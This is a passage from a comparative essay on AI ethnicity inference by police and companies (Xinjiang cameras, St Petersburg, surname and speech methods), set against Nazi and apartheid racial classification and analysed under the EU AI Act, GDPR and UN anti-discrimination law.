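| Method | Private user | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Live camera that labels passers-by "Uyghur" | Banned, if "race" includes ethnicity | Banned on the narrow reading of the last clause, allowed on the wide one |
| Search of stored footage by ethnicity | Arguably outside the ban if the footage is lawful | Probably outside the ban |
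| Ethnicity estimate from a surname | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| Speech test | Banned if it infers race, probably not if it infers nationality or dialect | The same, with the police exception as a further defence |

The ban fits live camera classification best, since it assigns each person to a group from the face. But a police force could record the street and run the classifier on the file a minute later. For live face recognition, which has its own ban, the Act prevents this workaround by counting short delays as "real-time". Article 5(1)(g) has no such rule, so it is unclear how old footage must be before it counts as a dataset.

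The biggest gap is the search of stored footage. An officer who searches for a bearded Uyghur, as in SenseTime's patent, is filtering images by physical features, which the exception explicitly permits. The best counterargument is that lawmakers had hair and eye colour in mind, and that inferring race goes beyond filtering "based on biometric data". But the Commission accepts labelling by ethnic group when developers balance their training data, so the exception cannot exclude ethnic labels altogether.

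The surname estimate fails the fourth condition because a name is not a physical or behavioural characteristic. Another part of Article 5 may still apply to how an office uses the estimate. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, illustrates banned "social scoring" with a welfare agency that estimates benefit fraud from data such as ethnic origin and skin colour. The Dutch childcare benefit model was similar, but the Dutch authorities used citizenship, so a lawyer would have to show that citizenship was equally irrelevant to the claim.

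Maharashtra's planned speech tool would count as using biometric data, at least where it analyses tone and accent rather than word choice. But it would look for Bangladeshis, and the ban's list of traits does not include nationality. Since 2017, Germany's asylum office has checked applicants' claims about their origin with software that estimates their dialect from a voice recording. Experts objected to the Indian tool because dialects cross borders. The German software is open to the same objection, but the ban has no rule about whether an inference is sound.

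The Act also does not stop a European company from selling a banned classifier abroad, because the ban covers only the EU market and use in the EU.

### Amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) gives the vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change, shows new bans on sexual images of people who have not consented and on child abuse material, but no change to Article 5(1)(g).

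A delay to the rules for high-risk systems makes the ban's exceptions more important. A system that infers protected traits from biometric data but falls outside the ban counts as high-risk, and the duties for such systems were originally due to begin in August 2026. The amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Until then, a police filter that fits the exception in the ban's last clause is subject to neither the ban nor the high-risk rules, and data protection law is the main restraint.

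Enforcement of the Act has barely begun. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) described a matter involving AI laboratories as the first test of the rules. No penalty under Article 5(1)(g) was known by December 2026, which may mean that nobody in the EU openly uses the systems it bans or that nobody is looking for them.

### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and most public bodies in the EU. It forbids processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, with ten exceptions, such as explicit consent. A separate directive lets police process such data only where strictly necessary and forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on these grounds. Supervisory authorities can order an organisation to stop the processing and can fine companies, and people can complain or sue.

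These rules close some of the gaps in the AI Act. A surname is ordinary data, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Court of Justice treats processing as sensitive if it can reveal sensitive information. An office that calculates each applicant's probable ethnicity from a name therefore creates sensitive data and needs one of the ten exceptions.

*Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, points out that the GDPR defines biometric data as data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, and gives them special protection only when they are used for that purpose. Facial data used to label a face without identifying anyone may not meet this definition. However, the label "Uyghur" attached to an identifiable person is still data about ethnic origin, so the label is specially protected even if the facial data are not.

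The two laws can also conflict. An app that guesses its users' ethnicity from selfies might be lawful under the GDPR if they gave explicit consent, but the AI Act has no exception for consent. The Future of Privacy Forum has asked for guidance on such cases, since the AI Act is not supposed to affect the GDPR. Enforcement is also uncertain. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) found that the ban on processing sensitive data does not rank high among the legal grounds for GDPR fines, and suggests that the ban's many exceptions may be part of the reason.

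### The United Nations

UN bodies can criticise what police do in Xinjiang but have little power to stop it. In an assessment published on 31 August 2022, the UN human rights office concluded that China had committed serious violations in the region and that its detention of Uyghurs and others "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". The office called on China to release everyone it had detained arbitrarily, and on companies to check whether their surveillance products contributed to the abuses. China rejected the report. In October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating it.

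The convention against racial discrimination binds China, which joined in 1981. In 2020 the committee that monitors it issued General Recommendation No. 36, on racial profiling by police. The committee warned about surveillance technology that tracks particular demographic groups and asked states to define the purpose and limits of algorithmic profiling tools before buying or using them. The recommendation covers all four test cases because it concerns profiling by ethnic origin, whatever the technique.

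The committee can require China to submit reports and answer questions in public. But the committee's recommendations are not binding, China has not agreed to let individuals complain to it, and China's reservation to the convention keeps disputes under it out of the International Court of Justice. Russia has accepted individual complaints, so a person singled out by St Petersburg's cameras could in principle bring a case to the committee after trying the Russian courts.

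### Should any ethnicity inference stay legal?

The best reason for exceptions is auditing for bias, which is impossible without some data or estimate of who belongs to each group. Before July 2026 the AI Act allowed only developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data for this purpose, a limit that *It's complicated* (2025) pointed out. The new Article 4a extends the permission to other developers and to organisations that use AI. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), auditors may use sensitive data only if other data are insufficient. They must limit access and re-use, share the data with no other party, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

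Medical research is a second reason for the exception. The Commission accepts sorting patients' images by skin colour, which can matter in diagnosing cancer. This weakens the ban only slightly, because doctors need to know the patient's skin colour, not their ethnic group.

Police can also have a legitimate reason to use appearance. Suppose a witness describes an attacker as East Asian, and cameras recorded 2,000 people nearby, 20 of them East Asian. A filter that correctly classifies 90 per cent of each group would select 18 of the 20 and 198 others. Officers would have 216 people to look at instead of 2,000, but with a one-in-ten chance of missing the attacker. A person watching the footage would do the same sorting more slowly.

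Critics reply that such exceptions open the way to abuse, and the evidence from China supports them. Hikvision advertised Uyghur detection as one search attribute among others. A filter used to find one suspect also finds every Uyghur on the recording, and it works the same way whether or not the officer has a reason for the search. Labels made for an audit can also be used to train a classifier. The AI Act also exempts research done before a product reaches the market, so a European laboratory could develop a system that nobody in the EU may lawfully use.

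This reply is convincing against open-ended exceptions, but less so against narrow ones. Article 4a shows how to write a narrow one, since an auditor who follows it has no list to hand over. The Act already limits police use of live face recognition in a similar way. Officers may use it only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, and must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In urgent cases they may start without permission, but must request it within 24 hours. Article 5(1)(g) imposes none of these conditions on searches of stored footage. The AI Act alone would probably not stop an officer from searching a year of recordings from a railway station for people who look Roma, without a suspect, a crime or a judge's permission.

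## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Robert Ritter's researchers measured heads and matched hair against samples, but they took names from police lists and worked out descent from family trees. They mostly did not pick people out by appearance, as an officer searching station recordings for people who look Roma would. How alike the two eras look therefore depends on which step and which German office one compares with the camera search.

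| | Reich Kinship Office | SS examiners in Poland | Police cameras in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Number of Jewish grandparents and, for some people, their own congregation or marriage | "Racial value", in four groups | "Uyghur", as an entry in the state register |
| Evidence | Church and civil records, with a racial opinion in a few cases | 21 visible traits | An image of the face |
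| Decision | Written ruling, often after months | A grade, after perhaps ten minutes | A score above or below a cut-off, almost at once |
| Consequence | Loss of a job, a marriage or protection from deportation | A farm, forced labour or expulsion | An alert or a stored label, which police may act on |
| Chance to object | Complaint to the Interior Ministry | None outside the SS | No known procedure |

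The cameras, like the SS examiners, judge strangers quickly by their appearance, often without telling them. Their labels are less alike. A camera's label is a guess at an entry on an identity card, so anyone who sees the card can check it, whereas an SS grade stood for nothing outside the examiner's own scheme and could not be checked. Uyghurs also use that name for themselves, while "Mischling of the second degree" was a status that existed only by decree.

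The Reich Kinship Office worked mainly from documents, and its closest modern parallel is Assam's citizenship register.

### Weak cues and starting odds

Reche added up similarities in noses and ears, and a neural network adds up hundreds of numbers that it has calculated from a face. In both cases, no single cue is enough to decide the answer. Essen-Möller's formula and BISG, the surname method, are also both versions of Bayes' theorem, with different starting odds. The theorem multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by how common the evidence is if the answer is yes, divided by how common it is if the answer is no.

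A face classifier also has starting odds, even if nobody states them. They come from the mix of faces in its training data, which researchers often balance on purpose. Suppose a developer trains a model on equal numbers of Uyghur and Han faces, and nine in ten of the faces it scores at 90 per cent in that mix are Uyghur. Because the starting odds were even, that score multiplies the odds by nine. On a street where one person in a hundred is Uyghur, the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the same score gives odds of 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8 per cent that the person is Uyghur. Hummel warned the courts of the same problem with *W*.

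The network has one statistical advantage. Training adjusts all its weights together, so cues that usually occur together need not count as separate evidence, whereas an expert who split one ear into ten details counted the same evidence repeatedly.

The larger difference is that the anthropologist compared one person with one possible parent, whose papers then supplied the "racial" category, while a face classifier has only patterns from other people's faces. Every person it classifies is therefore like a foundling, a case for which the German examiners had no sound method. A network trained on photographs from 1930s Germany might still have done better than guessing, since average colouring differed between the groups, but a face does not show whether a grandparent converted.

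Inferring ethnicity with AI is far cheaper and faster than Nazi racial classification was. One of Wastl's examinations could cost two months of a junior office worker's wages, while St Petersburg's software labels everyone who walks past a camera for a single licence fee. One Chinese city reached a rate of 500,000 ethnicity checks a month. At that rate, police would need about ten days to match the roughly 160,000 rulings that the Reich Kinship Office issued in twelve years.

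But the office's rulings were only a small part of the German system. Millions of couples and soldiers also had to provide information about their grandparents. They did much of the work themselves, by writing to parishes or filling in forms, so they knew what the state was asking. A person whose ethnicity an AI system infers from a camera image takes no part in the check and may not know about it.

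### Is it physiognomy?

Critics of face analysis often call it a revival of physiognomy. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the German writer Georg Christoph Lichtenberg's 1778 definition of physiognomy as the ability to tell the constitution of "the mind and the heart" from the outward body, chiefly the face. In the 2017 essay *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov trace the history of physiognomy, criticise two papers that claimed to predict criminality from photographs, and warn that algorithms can "launder" human prejudice so that it looks objective.

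The evidence against reading character from faces is good. In Inter Press Service's *Algorithms associating appearance with criminality have a dark past*, Catherine Stinson points out that one criminality study used mugshots for the convicts and pictures from work websites for everyone else, which alone could explain the result. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes an experiment in which people guessed from dating-site photographs whether somebody was wealthy. They guessed correctly about 57 per cent of the time, but only 51.5 per cent when the researchers had taken all the photographs under the same conditions, so most of the signal came from the choice of picture.

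Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, apply the word "physiognomic" more widely. Their definition covers software that infers a person's "protected class status", expressly including race, from physical characteristics, and they want lawmakers to abolish such systems. They expect critics to object that this groups harmless technologies with dangerous ones. They agree that it does, but reply that many common technologies rely on physiognomic principles without anyone saying so.

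Estimating ancestry is a different kind of claim from reading character. Children inherit their looks from their ancestors, so appearance is connected to ancestry, strongly for some groups. Khan and Fu's classifiers, for example, agreed almost perfectly about Korean and Icelandic faces. Calling an ethnicity classifier as baseless as a criminality detector is therefore scientifically wrong. Stinson makes a related point that using "phrenology", the old practice of reading character from the skull, as an insult leaves it unclear what is wrong with the new work.

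This defence is weaker for Balochi and Filipino faces, on which the same classifiers disagreed a great deal. It also covers only the inference from face to group. A police system that treats the group as suspect, as Dahua's did with its category for supposed Uyghur terrorists, adds an inference from group to character. The SS examiners made both inferences at once when they graded a person's worth by appearance. Stark and Hutson's term therefore fits the police system better than it fits the classifier. An auditor who uses the same classifier to check whether a face recognition system fails more often on one group makes no claim about anyone's character.

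Some critics base their case on the origins of these tools. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) notes that researchers developed the statistics behind machine learning in the service of eugenics, and compares face recognition with the standardised measurements of nineteenth-century police photography. This history helps explain why states wanted such tools, but it cannot show whether a method works. For example, anthropologists who wrote racial opinions used Essen-Möller's ratio, and DNA laboratories still use it. Also, no known staff, laws or archives link the German offices to the companies that sell ethnicity labels.

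### South Africa, where looks were the law

The Nuremberg Laws counted grandparents, so an examiner who judged by appearance could be wrong. South African law largely removed that possibility because it made appearance part of the definition. The Union of South Africa's *Population Registration Act* (1950) defined a white person as somebody who "in appearance obviously is, or who is generally accepted as a white person". People who looked white but whom others accepted as "coloured" did not count as white. A "native" was a member, in fact or by general acceptance, of an African "race or tribe", and everybody else was coloured.

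Posel's *What's in a name?* shows that this was deliberate. Some members of parliament wanted a test of "blood", but the designers of the law thought that a precise inquiry into descent would waste time and money. The minister responsible called race "the judgement of society". The government then left the decision to the 1951 census takers, many of them poorly educated supporters of the ruling party, and their decisions usually stood. Later classifiers chose their own tests, such as feeling earlobes or checking whether a pencil stayed in a person's hair. One official said he could tell a coloured man by the way he spat. According to one newspaper, officials in Johannesburg treated soccer players as natives and rugby players as coloured.

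Most face datasets get their labels in much the same way, and FairFace's annotators settled disagreements by majority. Papers Past's *Appeal Ruling Holds S.A Family Is White* reports that a three-man South African board also decided by majority in 1961, when it ruled against a family by two to one. On appeal, the judge had the six children file past him. He asked, "What is a white person? How can I judge?" and then decided that the father had the features of a European from the Mediterranean coast. A model trained on the officials' verdicts could probably have applied this law more consistently than they did, and it would have scored well because the correct answer was whatever people like them usually thought.

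Even this test could not be decided from a face. *Classification and Its Consequences* (Bowker and Star, 1999) describes Vic Wilkinson, a jazz musician from Cape Town. Officials reclassified him repeatedly as he married women of different races and moved house. He crossed the colour line for the fifth time at fifty, though a camera might have given him the same label throughout.

#### Boards and judges

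People could object to their classification before a board of at least three members, chaired by a judge or magistrate. They could bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, and could then appeal to the Supreme Court. The Act also let anyone object to somebody else's classification for a deposit of ten pounds, which the state refunded if the objection succeeded.

Erasmus, in *Negotiating racial boundaries*, studied 38 published judgments from 1956 to 1974 in which the courts decided a person's category. Individuals brought 33 of these appeals and won 24, while the government brought five and won one. The judges put little trust in looks. One called appearance a "deceptive" test, and another observed that the same two parents could have one child who looked white and another who looked native. They preferred the test of general acceptance and interpreted it generously. The board had demanded,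 among other things, that a white applicant speak like a white person and forsake any relatives who were not unquestionably white, but the judges refused to treat these demands as conditions that everybody had to meet. In *De Bruin v. Secretary for the Interior* (1973), the Witwatersrand Local Division reclassified a man because the board had not explained to him why he should give evidence himself, when he had no lawyer.

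These cases come from the law reports, which favour judgments that set precedents. Bowker and Star estimate that about 100,000 people applied for reclassification and say that few succeeded. Appeals took 14 months on average, and the minister told the House of Assembly (1967) that 353 were waiting. Waiting could do serious harm. After officials classed a Cape Town family as coloured in 1961, one daughter had to leave her white school. She studied by correspondence for eight years, because attending a coloured school might have counted as evidence against her. The family won only after a stranger lent them the money to appeal.

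The 1968 figures show that people had to seek a more privileged classification themselves. Officials moved 227 people to a more privileged category that year, all at their own request, and 38 to a less privileged one, 34 of whom had not asked to be moved.

The government also changed the rules when it lost. In 1967 a judge found that a woman could belong to more than one of the "coloured" subgroups and declared their definitions "void for vagueness". According to a later judgment on LawLibrary, a South African legal website, he foresaw that new legislation might apply to her again. The next year parliament put amended definitions into a statute, which the courts had no power to strike down. A 1969 law required people to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. The outcome favoured the individual in 18 of Erasmus's 21 cases from the 1960s and in 7 of 14 from the 1970s. The numbers are small,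 but one would expect a fall after these changes. The appeals corrected particular classifications, but the register lasted until 1991.

### Who can refuse, correct or bend a classification

In Nazi Germany, people received decisions on their descent as documents, which they could take to a ministry that overturned many such decisions. People flagged by a camera may never find out. Vera Zhou learned what the police system held on her because an alarm went off in a shopping mall, but a label stored for later searches doesn't trigger an alarm.

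The SS examiners worked on paper and also allowed no complaints, so software is not the reason people cannot contest a camera's label. A state could notify people of these labels and hear their objections, as South Africa did with its own classifications.

A wrong label is easier to correct in some places than in others. In China, a Han man whom a camera labels "Uyghur" can show the officer who stops him an identity card that states his ethnicity, but he cannot correct a stored label he does not know about. A man whom the St Petersburg cameras label "Central Asian" has no such document, because Russian passports no longer record ethnicity.

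The two systems differ in how many people could obstruct them by refusing to take part. The proof of ancestry depended on registrars, employers and some 30,000 parishes, and any of them could have delayed it. Few did so on principle, though slow compliance did push the Interior Ministry to lower its standard of proof. A camera system needs only a vendor, a buyer and a few operators, and if one vendor withdraws, another can build on an openly published model. The remaining delay comes at the end, when officers have to decide which of many thousands of alerts to follow up.

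Bending the rules for one person is also harder with an AI system. Calmeyer could accept a doubtful story of adultery in one family's petition. A sympathetic operator could raise a camera's cut-off, but that would spare the people with the lowest scores, who might not include the family the operator wanted to help.

### Failing and working

People who oppose ethnicity inference fear that the software makes too many mistakes, but they also fear that it works, a fear Yves Moreau expressed about models that track Tibetans and Uyghurs.

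In a city of a million people with a minority of 10,000, raising a system's accuracy from 70 to 99 per cent for both groups would mean that it wrongly flags 287,100 fewer people in the majority and correctly flags 2,900 more in the minority. If police detain the people it flags, the improvement benefits the majority but harms the minority.

A campaign that relies on error rates may therefore lose its argument. Image models are improving, and a vendor whose system reaches 99 per cent accuracy can say it has dealt with the objection. Error rates still matter a great deal where the purpose is legitimate, as in an audit for bias, and where the method is as weak as Maharashtra's speech test. But no error rate could make it acceptable to single out a minority for detention.

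#### Errors and discretion as escape routes

Under the Nazis, a mistake in a person's favor could save their life. False stories of adultery helped some of Calmeyer's petitioners, and a search that took years helped Jellinek.

The system's sloppiness did not make it kind. Its errors harmed some people and spared others, and officials tended to use their discretion to help people with connections, as with the two sisters, only one of whom had Winifred Wagner's support. Würth used his discretion to choose people for deportation. Most of the people the regime murdered never had a case in which an official could use discretion.

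Even so, these routes mattered to the people who found them, and automation makes them harder to use. A camera system classifies people too quickly for them to gain time, and they cannot show it a baptismal certificate. The software still makes mistakes, but people cannot plan around mistakes they don't know about. Face recognition linked to a register is even harder to escape. Zhou could hope to pass as Han as long as people only looked at her, but not once the system had matched her face to her record. When officers trust a database without question, the effect is the same as that of a rule one Reich Kinship Office employee proposed without success, which would have barred any evidence against registry documents.

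### Objections to the Nazi analogy

On 24 June 2019, after a US congresswoman called migrant detention centres "concentration camps", the US Holocaust Memorial Museum said it "unequivocally rejects" efforts to draw analogies between the Holocaust and other events. One of its historians, Friedberg (2019), had already argued that careless analogies "may demonize, demean, and intimidate their targets". She complained that people across the political spectrum used the Holocaust to attack any policy they disliked.

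Nearly 600 scholars asked the museum to retract its statement. In *An Open Letter to the Director of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum*, published in The New York Review of Books, they called the museum's blanket rejection of analogies "fundamentally ahistorical" and said it made learning from the past almost impossible. A second letter followed two days later, the Institute on the Holocaust and Genocide's *Open Letter from Scholars of Genocide Studies Concerning USHMM's Position* (2019). Like the museum, its signatories disliked "facile, mindless and crass" analogies, but they wanted to keep responsible comparison. The historian Peter Gordon wrote in The New York Review of Books that two events can differ in many ways and still be comparable. He argued that if every crime were beyond comparison, "Never Again" would mean nothing, because nothing could happen again.

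Gordon and the letter writers are right about the principle, and Friedberg's warning still applies to much loose talk about cameras. Calling an engineer a Nazi does not help anyone judge a false positive rate. Loose comparisons also mislead people about Germany. The AI Now Institute's *artificial intelligence experts issue urgent warning against facial scanning* quotes a report's claim that physiognomy fell out of favour because of its association with Nazi race science. That association is real, but a reader could easily imagine that the regime found its Jewish victims by studying faces, when it relied mainly on lists and registers. Anyone who treats face measurement as the warning sign will worry about face classifiers and overlook a citizenship field in a tax office's risk model.

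Comparing ethnicity inference by AI with Nazi racial classification is also different from comparing it with genocide. South Africa classified its whole population by race for four decades, with terrible results but without a programme of extermination, while in annexed Poland the Germans murdered Jews whom the SS had never racially examined. Because individual classification and mass murder can each occur without the other, a camera's resemblance to an SS examiner is weak evidence of what the police will do next.

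The two cases are most alike in the purpose of the classification. In both Nazi Germany and Xinjiang, the state decided which groups counted and restricted the lives of people in one of them, using whatever evidence was convenient. The severity of the restrictions has to be established separately for each place. The UN human rights office based its 2022 findings on the treatment of people in Xinjiang, so those findings don't depend on a comparison with Germany.
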